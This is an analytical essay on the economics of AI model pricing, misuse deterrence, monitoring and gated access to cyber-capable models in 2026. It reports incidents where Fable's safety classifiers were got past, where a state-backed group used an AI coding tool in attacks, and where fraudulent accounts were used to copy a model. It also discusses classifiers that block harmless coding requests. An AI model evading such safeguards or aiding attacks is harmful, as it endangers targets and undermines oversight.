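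Gundogan and colleagues found that the default amount of reasoning affects how much people buy only if they value the convenience of not changing it. Large customers with engineers to adjust the settings are therefore fairly safe from overbuying, while casual users are more exposed. A higher default can also benefit users, because more reasoning often gives better answers.

Customers also have to trust the company's token count, because they see only the text and have no way to check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

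One remedy would be to make companies disclose the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token, so that customers could spot unlikely splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a dishonest company doesn't need the longest one to overcharge. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that finds somewhat longer plausible splits, and showed with several open-weight models that a company could gain more from overcharging than it would spend running the algorithm.

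They propose charging by the character. They proved that, if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only pricing each token in proportion to its number of characters removes the incentive to miscount. If tokens average four characters, a price of $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters, and the company's average margin stays the same.

This proves that companies could overcharge, not that any of them do. A company that earns billions from honest counts has a strong reason not to, since it would face lawsuits and lose customers if caught. Charging by the character would solve only part of the problem, because the company would still earn more when the model wrote longer answers, and customers couldn't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

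### How far competition limits prices

A company can charge a customer no more than the extra value its model offers over the next best choice. For many tasks, that choice is an open-weight model, often a Chinese one. At the end of 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Most users apparently thought the closed models were better in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, or distrusted the open-weight ones.

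That changed quickly in 2026. Asplund reports in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small share of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by July, and that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. The news site Forkast, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models account for 46% of the tokens American businesses use on OpenRouter.

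These shares overstate the loss of revenue to American companies. If Chinese models supply half the tokens at a tenth of the price, they account for only 9% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract.

Chinese models aren't all cheap, either. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Neon and more than GPT-6.2 Sol. Forkast lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.435 and $0.87, after a standing 75% discount. At those prices, the reference task of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens costs 3.7 cents, compared with 96 cents on the top American models.

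OpenAI's price cuts in July were largest where this competition was strongest. Luna's price fell to $0.20 and $1.20, so the reference task costs 2.6 cents, less than on DeepSeek. Sol's price didn't change. Forkast interprets the cuts as a defence against Chinese models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* instead emphasises efficiency, and describes engineering work that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

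Both explanations may be partly right, but a 20% cost saving is too small to explain an 80% price cut. If serving Luna had cost a quarter of its old price, the saving would have lowered that cost to a fifth of the old price, which is the new price, leaving OpenAI no margin. Unless Luna had been unusually profitable or OpenAI found other savings, OpenAI gave up most of its margin on the model. This fits the markup rule, because buyers of small models have many substitutes and respond strongly to price.

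Bergemann and colleagues reach a similar result in slides that extend their model to one leading company and a group of open-source competitors selling at marginal cost. They assume that buyers can fine-tune the leader's model but not the competitors'. Buyers with a low index use only the open models. Those in the middle buy from the leader, which has to give them enough tokens that they don't want to buy cheap extra ones elsewhere. Buyers at the top get the same amount as they would from a monopolist, though presumably at a lower price, since they too could now switch to the open models. Competition from weaker models therefore helps buyers at the bottom and in the middle most, and only a rival with an equally strong model helps buyers at the top much.

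For the top models, that rival is usually OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their flagship prices by 20% this autumn, which benefited customers. The two companies still charge identical rates, which could mean they compete closely or that neither sees much to gain from undercutting the other.

Anthropic lost $600 million of revenue to lower prices between the second and third quarters, which gives some idea of the total effect of its price reductions. According to EconoTimes, the figure covers discounts in customers' contracts as well as new model pricing. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. At the earlier prices, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, so customers paid about 3.4% less on average. The quarter ended in September, so the figure probably doesn't include the autumn price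 cut to Anthropic's top model. If serving costs were 15% of revenue, a 3.4% price reduction would raise them to about 15.5% and lower the gross margin only from 85% to 84.5%.

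## Whether a high price reduces misuse

Misuse means using a model to cause serious harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. A higher price would probably reduce misuse a little, because some harmful users would buy less, but legitimate users would buy less too. If both groups cut their use by 10%, the amount of harm per useful task would stay the same. A high price works as a safety measure only if it deters harmful users more than legitimate ones.

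A simple rule predicts whom a price deters. A user goes ahead when

*G* > *P* + *qL*

where *G* is the expected gain from using the model, *P* is the price, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss if that happens.

Suppose a student gains $30 from a month's use of a model, and a fraud group gains $5,000. The student risks no penalty. The group has a 10% chance of getting caught and losing $10,000, so its expected penalty is $1,000. At $20 a month, both buy. At $40, the student stops buying, but the group keeps buying until the price reaches $4,000. Raising the chance of getting caught to 50% would deter the group without raising the student's $20 price, because the group's expected penalty of $5,000 plus the $20 price would exceed its gain.

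This works only if the penalty is serious. Knowing it will be caught won't deter the group if all it can lose is a $20 account.

The gain also depends on the alternatives. If the group could make $4,600 a month with a free open-weight model, the frontier model would add only $400 a month. If it were priced above that, the group would switch to the free model, but people would still lose nearly as much to the fraud, and the frontier company could no longer detect it.

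Some harmful users hardly respond to price, and those using stolen accounts don't pay at all. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a passage in Anthropic's prospectus about an attack in September 2025. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about 30 targets, including banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. Doubling the price of tokens would hardly have mattered to such a group.

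### The best single charge

A company usually can't tell in advance which requests will do harm, so any charge for harm falls on everyone. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) derives how high a uniform charge should be. The paper is about congestion, but the result applies to other harms. If every user does the same harm per unit, the price should exceed marginal cost by the amount of that harm. If users differ and their demand depends only on price, the best charge is an average of their harms, weighted by how strongly each user responds to price.

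The reasoning, which Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, sets out for students at MIT, is fairly short. Suppose the charge is already *t* and the company raises it slightly. User *i*, who does *hᵢ* of harm per unit, cuts use by *rᵢ* units for each extra dollar. Each unit given up was worth *t* more to the user than it cost to produce, so society loses *t* and avoids *hᵢ* of harm. At the best charge these losses and gains are equal when added up over all users, which gives

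*t* = Σ*rᵢhᵢ* / Σ*rᵢ*

Suppose 999 harmless users each cut their use by 1 unit for each dollar added to the price per unit, while one harmful user cuts use by 0.1 units and does $10,000 of harm per unit. Each added dollar then prevents $1,000 of harm (0.1 × $10,000) and reduces total use by 999.1 units. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the best charge, about $1 per unit, even though each harmful unit costs other people $10,000.

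The table shows what happens if the harmful user responds more or less strongly.

| Harmful user's cut in use per dollar | Best charge per unit | Harm prevented | Value of use given up | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.01 units | $0.10 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.1 units | $1 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 unit | $10 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If all 1,000 users buy 100 units each, the harmful user does $1 million of harm. The $1 charge prevents 0.1% of it. With a charge above about $2, harmless users would give up work worth more than the harm prevented. At $10, the charge would prevent $10,000 of harm and cost users about $50,000 in lost work.

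These charges are added to marginal cost, and most API prices are already well above that. By Rolfes's estimate of serving costs, Claude Opus 5.5 sells for $12 to $14 more per million output tokens than it costs to serve. Misuse justifies raising that price only if the weighted average harm exceeds that margin, and nobody knows how large the harm is. The elasticities that Demirer and colleagues estimated are for software developers in general, and harmful users may respond to price very differently.

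The case for a charge is stronger on flat-rate subscriptions, where extra tokens within the limit are free and so priced below marginal cost. A company that moves heavy agent use to token billing, probably to save money, also makes harmful use more expensive.

Diamond's formula can also overstate the best charge. According to Diamond, the charge should be lower if the most harmful users tend to care little about price and a lot about congestion. In Struyven's example of two drivers, the best toll is zero even though each driver is a nuisance to the other. A toll deters the driver who cares about money, and the other then drives more. Similarly, when AI chips are scarce, a high price could drive away harmless users and make the service faster, and a harmful user in a hurry may then use it more.

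### Abuse that earns very little per use

Price matters most when the gain from each use is tiny, as it is with spam. Suppose a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message, and writing one takes 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. A million messages then bring in $1,000. At list prices, they cost $200 to write on GPT-6 Luna and $16,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The flagship's price already keeps this spammer away, so raising it further would achieve nothing. OpenAI would have to raise Luna's price more than fivefold to have the same effect, which would hurt anyone whose useful task is worth only slightly more than it costs. The spammer could also switch to a cheap open-weight model. The price that deters spam is that of the cheapest adequate model anywhere, and no single company controls it.

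The case for charging something is stronger for accounts that are now free. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A banned user can replace a free account at no cost, but if accounts carried a fee, the user would have to pay again after each ban.

A $20 fee per account would probably stop a small-time spammer, but not a company that spends many millions on training AI models. According to 袁, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If every account had been free, the fee would have added $480,000 to the developers' costs, or about 3 cents per exchange.

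The same fee deters more misuse if the company detects abuse faster. Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had banned each one after 50, a $20 fee would have come to 40 cents per exchange instead of about 3 cents. Harmless users would still have paid $20, so faster detection raises the effective price only for people who break the rules.

A company could go further and ask for a deposit, which it would return after a few months without violations. Honest users would lose very little, though some couldn't afford to pay up front. The company would also have to avoid banning people wrongly. 袁 reports that users appealed 398,000 of the bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those, or about one in nine. One user lost a year-old account because Anthropic's system judged them to be under 18.

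Cheap subscriptions can also encourage people to resell access. In June, a $200 Claude plan could supply about $8,000 of use at API prices, so someone who resold all of it at half the API price would have made a profit of $3,800. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who sell access to users in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Most of those buyers may be doing ordinary work, but resale makes misuse harder to trace because Anthropic sees only the broker's account. Narrowing the gap between subscription and API prices would reduce the incentive to resell.

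### Attacks that need a lot of computing

A high price is a bigger obstacle when an attack needs a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours, and roughly $100,000 of use at API prices, to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a method of signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

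Anthropic did this as research. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly helped with project management. Expert work of this kind therefore no longer requires an expert in the field, and money is one of the remaining obstacles to doing it.

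Most individuals can't afford work that costs $100,000. Doubling the price to $200,000 would also rule out a criminal group that expected to make $150,000, but not one that expected to make millions. It would also rule out many academics, who earn little or nothing from reviewing such schemes. A high price on work this expensive could therefore easily deter more defenders than attackers.

This obstacle also shrinks quickly. If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found on its benchmarks, work that costs $100,000 today will cost less than $8,000 in a year. If the cost falls 40% a year, as Zhu found, the same work will cost $60,000. A company that relied on price to keep dangerous work out of reach would have to keep raising the price of old capabilities while its competitors cut theirs.

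Price can also deter attacks that rarely succeed, because the attacker has to pay for failed attempts too. If an attack would earn $5,000 and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, it is worth trying only if an attempt costs less than $5. The reference task from the first section costs 96 cents on the most expensive American models, so the price would have to rise more than fivefold to deter this attacker. If a better model raised the chance of success to one in 100, an attempt would be worth up to $50, and the price would have to rise more than fiftyfold.

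### What Anthropic earned from customers who broke its rules

Companies also earn money from the customers they are supposed to stop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's prospectus that customers who broke the company's rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The article puts total revenue for that period at $33.242 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

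The estimate covers customers who violated either the usage policy, which deals with harmful uses, or the commercial terms, which contain many other rules. It therefore does not measure revenue from dangerous use alone. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude from unsupported countries, resell it without approval, or use it to build competing products or train competing models. For example, a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude to write accounting software breaks these terms without endangering anyone.

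Location and ownership probably account for a good part of the 5% to 7%. 袁 thinks Chinese users supplied a considerable share, but this is an inference, since the filing doesn't identify the customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes reports that large Chinese firms used Claude despite the ban. Large firms can spend far more on tokens than a typical fraud group, so even a few of them could make up much of the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), an updated policy, effective 12 November, also excludes companies based elsewhere if someone in an unsupported area controls them.

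Some breaches that look purely commercial may still lead to harm. Zhou reports Anthropic's warning that competitors could use large numbers of API queries to copy its models' abilities without its safety controls. Such copying would also help Anthropic's rivals, so the company has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but the danger could still be real.

The share of revenue is therefore a poor measure of the amount of harm. A customer planning a serious crime might spend $50, while a harmless customer in a country Anthropic doesn't serve might spend $5 million. The estimate also includes only the violators Anthropic has found, and the company expects the figure to change as its monitoring improves.

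It does show how much money is at stake for the company. If serving these customers cost the usual 15% or so of what they paid, they contributed between $1.4 billion and $2 billion after that cost. Anthropic's operating loss over the same period was about $1.26 billion. Without these customers, it would have lost between $2.7 billion and $3.2 billion, unless it could have sold the same computing power to someone else.

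The company probably could have sold some of the computing capacity that enforcement freed, because it was short of computing power in the third quarter. Enforcement costs a company least when its chips are fully used, because it can serve other customers instead or cut its purchases of expensive capacity.

Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects violators' share of revenue to fall. It has told investors that the expanded enforcement may slow growth. This is evidence that a company will give up some revenue to enforce its rules, though Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public and had good reason to deal with the problem first. The filing describes the delay between providing a service and catching a violation as common across the industry, and the company gets paid during that delay.

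A regulator could take away what companies earn from violators, so that they no longer profited from slow enforcement. But if the penalty applied only to violations the company had found, the company would have a reason to look less carefully. The regulator would need an independent estimate of total violations, perhaps from outside auditors who checked a random sample of accounts.

### Who pays for monitoring

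In the example with 1,000 users, the best charge produced a net benefit of about $500. Suppose the company instead monitors all 100,000 units at a cent each, for $1,000, and has a 50% chance of stopping the harmful user before any harm occurs. The expected benefit is $500,000. If the company also wrongly bans ten harmless users, they lose about $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total, but monitoring still does far better than the charge. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that monitoring would still do better if it were much more expensive and much less accurate.

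The company initially pays for monitoring. Anthropic's usage policy describes a Safeguards Team that looks for violations and can warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or end it. Automatic safeguards also block some answers as the model produces them, though a blocked answer doesn't necessarily mean the user broke the rules. Customers presumably pay for part of this work through higher prices, whether or not they do anything risky.

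Anthropic's commercial terms place obligations and risks on business customers besides the price. Customers must cooperate with reasonable checks on their identity and on how they use Claude. They are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so a company that builds a product on Claude has to monitor its own users. If Anthropic suspends a customer, it accepts no liability for the resulting losses, even if the customer's business shuts down for a day.

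The terms also require the customer to defend Anthropic and pay any damages if a third party sues Anthropic over use that broke the usage policy. Anthropic loses this protection if the claim arises from its own wilful misconduct or breach of contract. Each company's liability to the other is generally limited to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but that limit doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover third-party claims.

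This arrangement works well when the customer is a large company with a reputation to protect, but it does little when the customer is a fraud group that used a false name and has disappeared. The victims then bear the loss or try to recover it from Anthropic. If courts rarely make AI companies pay for such losses, the companies will spend less on monitoring than the harm would justify.

Monitoring can also reduce a company's sales, because the company may need to keep records of what customers send. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's top model, Fable, among the reasons for its slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz doesn't say the data was kept for monitoring, but records kept for monitoring could also worry customers with confidential data.

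### Whether thin margins weaken monitoring

A company with a thin margin has less money for monitoring. If checking a million output tokens costs 20 cents, that is 1% of the price on Claude Opus 5.5 but 40% on GPT-6 Luna, where it could easily exceed the whole margin. The seller of a cheap model would probably check only a sample or use a cruder filter. Such light checking may be acceptable for dangerous expert work, which small models do less well, but it is a poor fit for spam and simple fraud, for which a small model is good enough.

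A high margin also gives the company a reason to tolerate misuse, because banning a customer means losing more profit. Suppose a customer who breaks the rules spends $10,000 a month, and the company expects keeping the account to cost it $5,000 a month in lawsuits, regulatory trouble and lost reputation. With an 85% margin, the customer brings in $8,500 after serving costs, so the company makes more money by keeping the account. With a 10% margin, the customer brings in only $1,000, so the company is better off closing it.

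It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A high margin lets a company afford good monitoring, but doesn't make it spend the money that way. A law requiring a certain standard of monitoring would deal with much of the second problem. It would also set a minimum price for cheap models, since sellers would have to recover the cost of the checks.

According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Its managers can therefore defend giving up profitable customers, though this duty doesn't specify how much revenue they should give up.

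AI companies would find it hardest to cut off customers who break their rules if demand fell. Anthropic has $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Kahn warns that commitments like these could put heavy pressure on margins if demand slowed. Chips that Anthropic had already paid for would then sit idle, so nearly everything a violator paid would add to profit, and no other customers would be waiting to take the violator's place.

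## Choosing who gets access instead of raising the price

A premium tier gives a better model to anyone who pays more. Under gated access, the company instead checks who applicants are and what they want the model for, and turns away those who fail. Deterring the fraud group in the previous section by price alone would take about $4,000 a month. Gated access could keep the group out at any price, but only if the company could tell it apart from honest customers.

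A gated model can cost more than an open one, or the same amount. The table's prices come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, its June announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

| Model | Launched in 2026 | Who could use it at launch | Input, per million tokens | Output | A task of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens |
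|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Approved organisations | $25 | $125 | $3.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | General public | $10 | $50 | $1.20 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Approved organisations | $10 | $50 | $1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | General public | $8 | $40 | $0.96 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Approved applicants | $8 | $40 | $0.96 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Approved organisations | $20 | $100 | $2.40 |

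### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator, drew wide attention to the question of who should get access to a model. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions over the next nine months, up to the full model with 1.5 billion. This staged release gave researchers time to look for misuse. But in the end anyone could download the same files, and OpenAI couldn't take them back.

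In 2022 the governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface, so the developer can limit what they do, watch for misuse and withdraw access. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-3, which it first offered through an API with a waiting list. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a scale of access that runs from fully closed models through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open models.

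Anthropic's current arrangement doesn't fit any single point on that scale, because different people have different permissions on the same model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. They used it in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had equally capable models. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

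Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic grants Mythos permissions by subject. Its security partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, and it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers. Each group would still have the classifiers for the other's field, so a security firm wouldn't get help with biological viruses, for example.

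The two products share a model, so the limits on who can use Mythos are effective only if the classifiers on Fable work. Someone who could get past all of them would have much of what Mythos offers without applying. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

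### Who qualifies and what they pay

At first, Anthropic chose its partners itself. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic picked organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

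Since October, security professionals have been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, all of which include Mythos.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
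| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and confirm that it has certain protections, including background checks for the upper two levels. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, advertises its services publicly and can supply a recent report or client reference. Some work, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, is forbidden at every level.

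Approval doesn't raise the token price, and on subscriptions Mythos follows the same usage rules as Fable. In July Anthropic said the programme itself was free, but people on the free plan can't join.

Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free credits to Project Glasswing and other participants in the Mythos Preview trial. Split equally among the first 50 partners, that would be $2 million each, or about 670,000 of the reference tasks in the first table. The credits cost Anthropic much less than their face value. If serving costs were 15% of the list price, providing the full amount would cost about $15 million, plus whatever Anthropic could have earned by using the same chips for other customers.

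The money matters most to volunteers who maintain open-source software, who could pass a background check but couldn't afford access. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional fund of $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source code.

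### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched as a pilot with $10 million in API credits. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask applicants what defensive work they plan to do, and it decides how much access to give them based on identity, risk and intended use. In August it added two levels, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

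Anthropic removes safeguards from a general model, whereas OpenAI sells a separate security model to approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. According to TrustList, customers need Red access and then a further approval to use this model.

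GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did. The higher price may reflect the cost of training and supervising a specialist model for few customers, or how much security firms will pay. Gated access makes price discrimination easier, because a company that has verified its customers knows who they are and what they use the model for, and can stop them reselling it. Anthropic has the same information about Mythos users but charges them the Fable price.

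### How the US government controlled releases in 2026

The US government also influenced who could use frontier models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't require a licence.

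Ten days later, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. DW notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

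The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm from this technique. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though government testers agreed that its safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong.

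The government let selected US organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers now get the older model more often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the action and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department was therefore able to take a leading model off the market within days.

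DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This restriction didn't last long either, since OpenAI was cutting prices on the smaller GPT-5.6 models by late July. Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Companies have reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme if the government can block a release when they refuse. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them.

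Export controls based on nationality are a very crude form of gated access. They exclude billions of harmless people but don't exclude American criminals. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans in June, but records of nationality would also make it easier for the government to exclude particular groups in future.

### What a check on 100,000 applicants achieves

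Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a gated model and ten of them are malicious. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The check therefore stops nine attackers, lets one through and turns away about 5,000 legitimate users. Only about one in 560 rejected applicants is malicious, so a rejection alone is not a good reason to believe that someone planned to do harm.

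Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attacker would do and how much a legitimate user loses. Let *N* be the number of applicants, *m* the number who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious applicants the check catches and *f* the share of legitimate ones it rejects. If each attacker would do *H* of harm, each rejected user loses *L*, and checking an applicant costs *k*, the check does more good than harm when

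*smH* > *f*(*N* − *m*)*L* + *Nk*

If a rejected user loses $1,000 and checks cost nothing, each attacker would have to do at least $556,000 of harm for checks to be worthwhile. At $20 a check, the threshold rises to about $778,000. A serious attack on a bank or hospital could easily cost more than that, but a typical small fraud wouldn't. The calculation should count only harm the attacker couldn't have done with another available model.

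The number of attackers matters as much as the quality of the check. If 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants were malicious, the same check would stop 900 of them and turn away 4,950 legitimate users. If running the check cost nothing, it would be worthwhile as long as each attacker it stopped would have done more than $5,500 of harm. Companies should therefore check applicants most carefully before giving them access to abilities that attract attackers, such as writing exploits.

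Letting rejected applicants try again, as Anthropic does after seven days, can also help a lot. If the second check were independent of the first and everyone who was rejected reapplied, the number of legitimate users turned away would fall from 5,000 to 250, while the expected number of attackers stopped would fall only from nine to about eight. But if applicants had ten independent tries, about six or seven of the ten attackers would eventually get in. Real checks aren't independent, because a small firm that lacks the right documents will probably still lack them a week later.

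### Graded permissions

A company can lose fewer legitimate users by offering rejected applicants a limited version instead of nothing. Suppose the limited version gives a legitimate user 80% of the $1,000 benefit of full access but allows an attacker to do only 10% of the harm. If each attacker with full access would do $400,000 of harm, offering the limited version is worthwhile even though rejecting applicants outright isn't.

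| What happens to people who fail the check | Harm prevented | Value lost by legitimate users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives them nothing | $3.6 million | $5 million | −$1.4 million |
| The company gives them the limited version | $3.24 million | $1 million | $2.24 million |
| The same, but only 5,000 legitimate users need full access and apply for it | $3.24 million | $50,000 | $3.19 million |

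In the last row, only people who ask for the dangerous abilities go through the strict check, because the other 95,000 or so users are content with the limited version. The check wrongly rejects 250 people, who lose $200 each. This assumes that all ten attackers ask for full access, as they would if the limited version were of little use to them.

Under Anthropic's three-level system, an applicant who doesn't qualify for Red Team Access can generally still get Defense Access, often while waiting for the decision. Fable is also a limited version, but everyone can use it for most subjects without applying.

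Letting Fable's classifiers block many harmless requests can be reasonable because most users lose little when Opus answers instead. If one million sessions produced 50,000 unnecessary switches and each cost the user $2, the total would be $100,000, and preventing a single serious attack could justify that. But some users lose much more than others. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, so someone researching new drugs might hardly have been able to use Fable for work, while an accountant would have noticed no difference.

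A company can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, at normal token rates, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Approved security firms can also apply to run Mythos for clients who see only the finished report. These arrangements could extend much of the benefit to thousands of small companies that would never pass a check themselves, although they would have to trust the intermediary firm or tool.

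### Whether gates favour large institutions

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large companies are better at lobbying. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and they had a better tool for about six months before smaller competitors could apply for it.

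Anthropic had a good reason to begin with companies such as Microsoft and Apple. A flaw in their software affects hundreds of millions of people, so fixing it protects more users than fixing one in a small company's website. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Starting with a few organisations also limits the number of places from which the model could leak.

That reason became weaker once Anthropic had a working application process. Independent researchers can now get Defense Access, but they can't get permission to write exploits, even if that is their job. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, members of Project Glasswing moved to the top level without new approval for current models, while newcomers wait with no deadline for a decision. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious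 about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, so a capable company could get less access because of where it is based or whom it serves.

A high price would favour large institutions too. A security volunteer with no budget is better off with restricted access and free credits than with open access at $3 a task. But a small firm with money and no staff to manage background checks and secure devices might prefer to pay more.

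### Privacy and stolen accounts

A company can't check how people use its model without seeing their traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, unless a customer has an exemption. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that safety monitoring may now expose their data to government view. Security teams' data is especially sensitive because their requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems.

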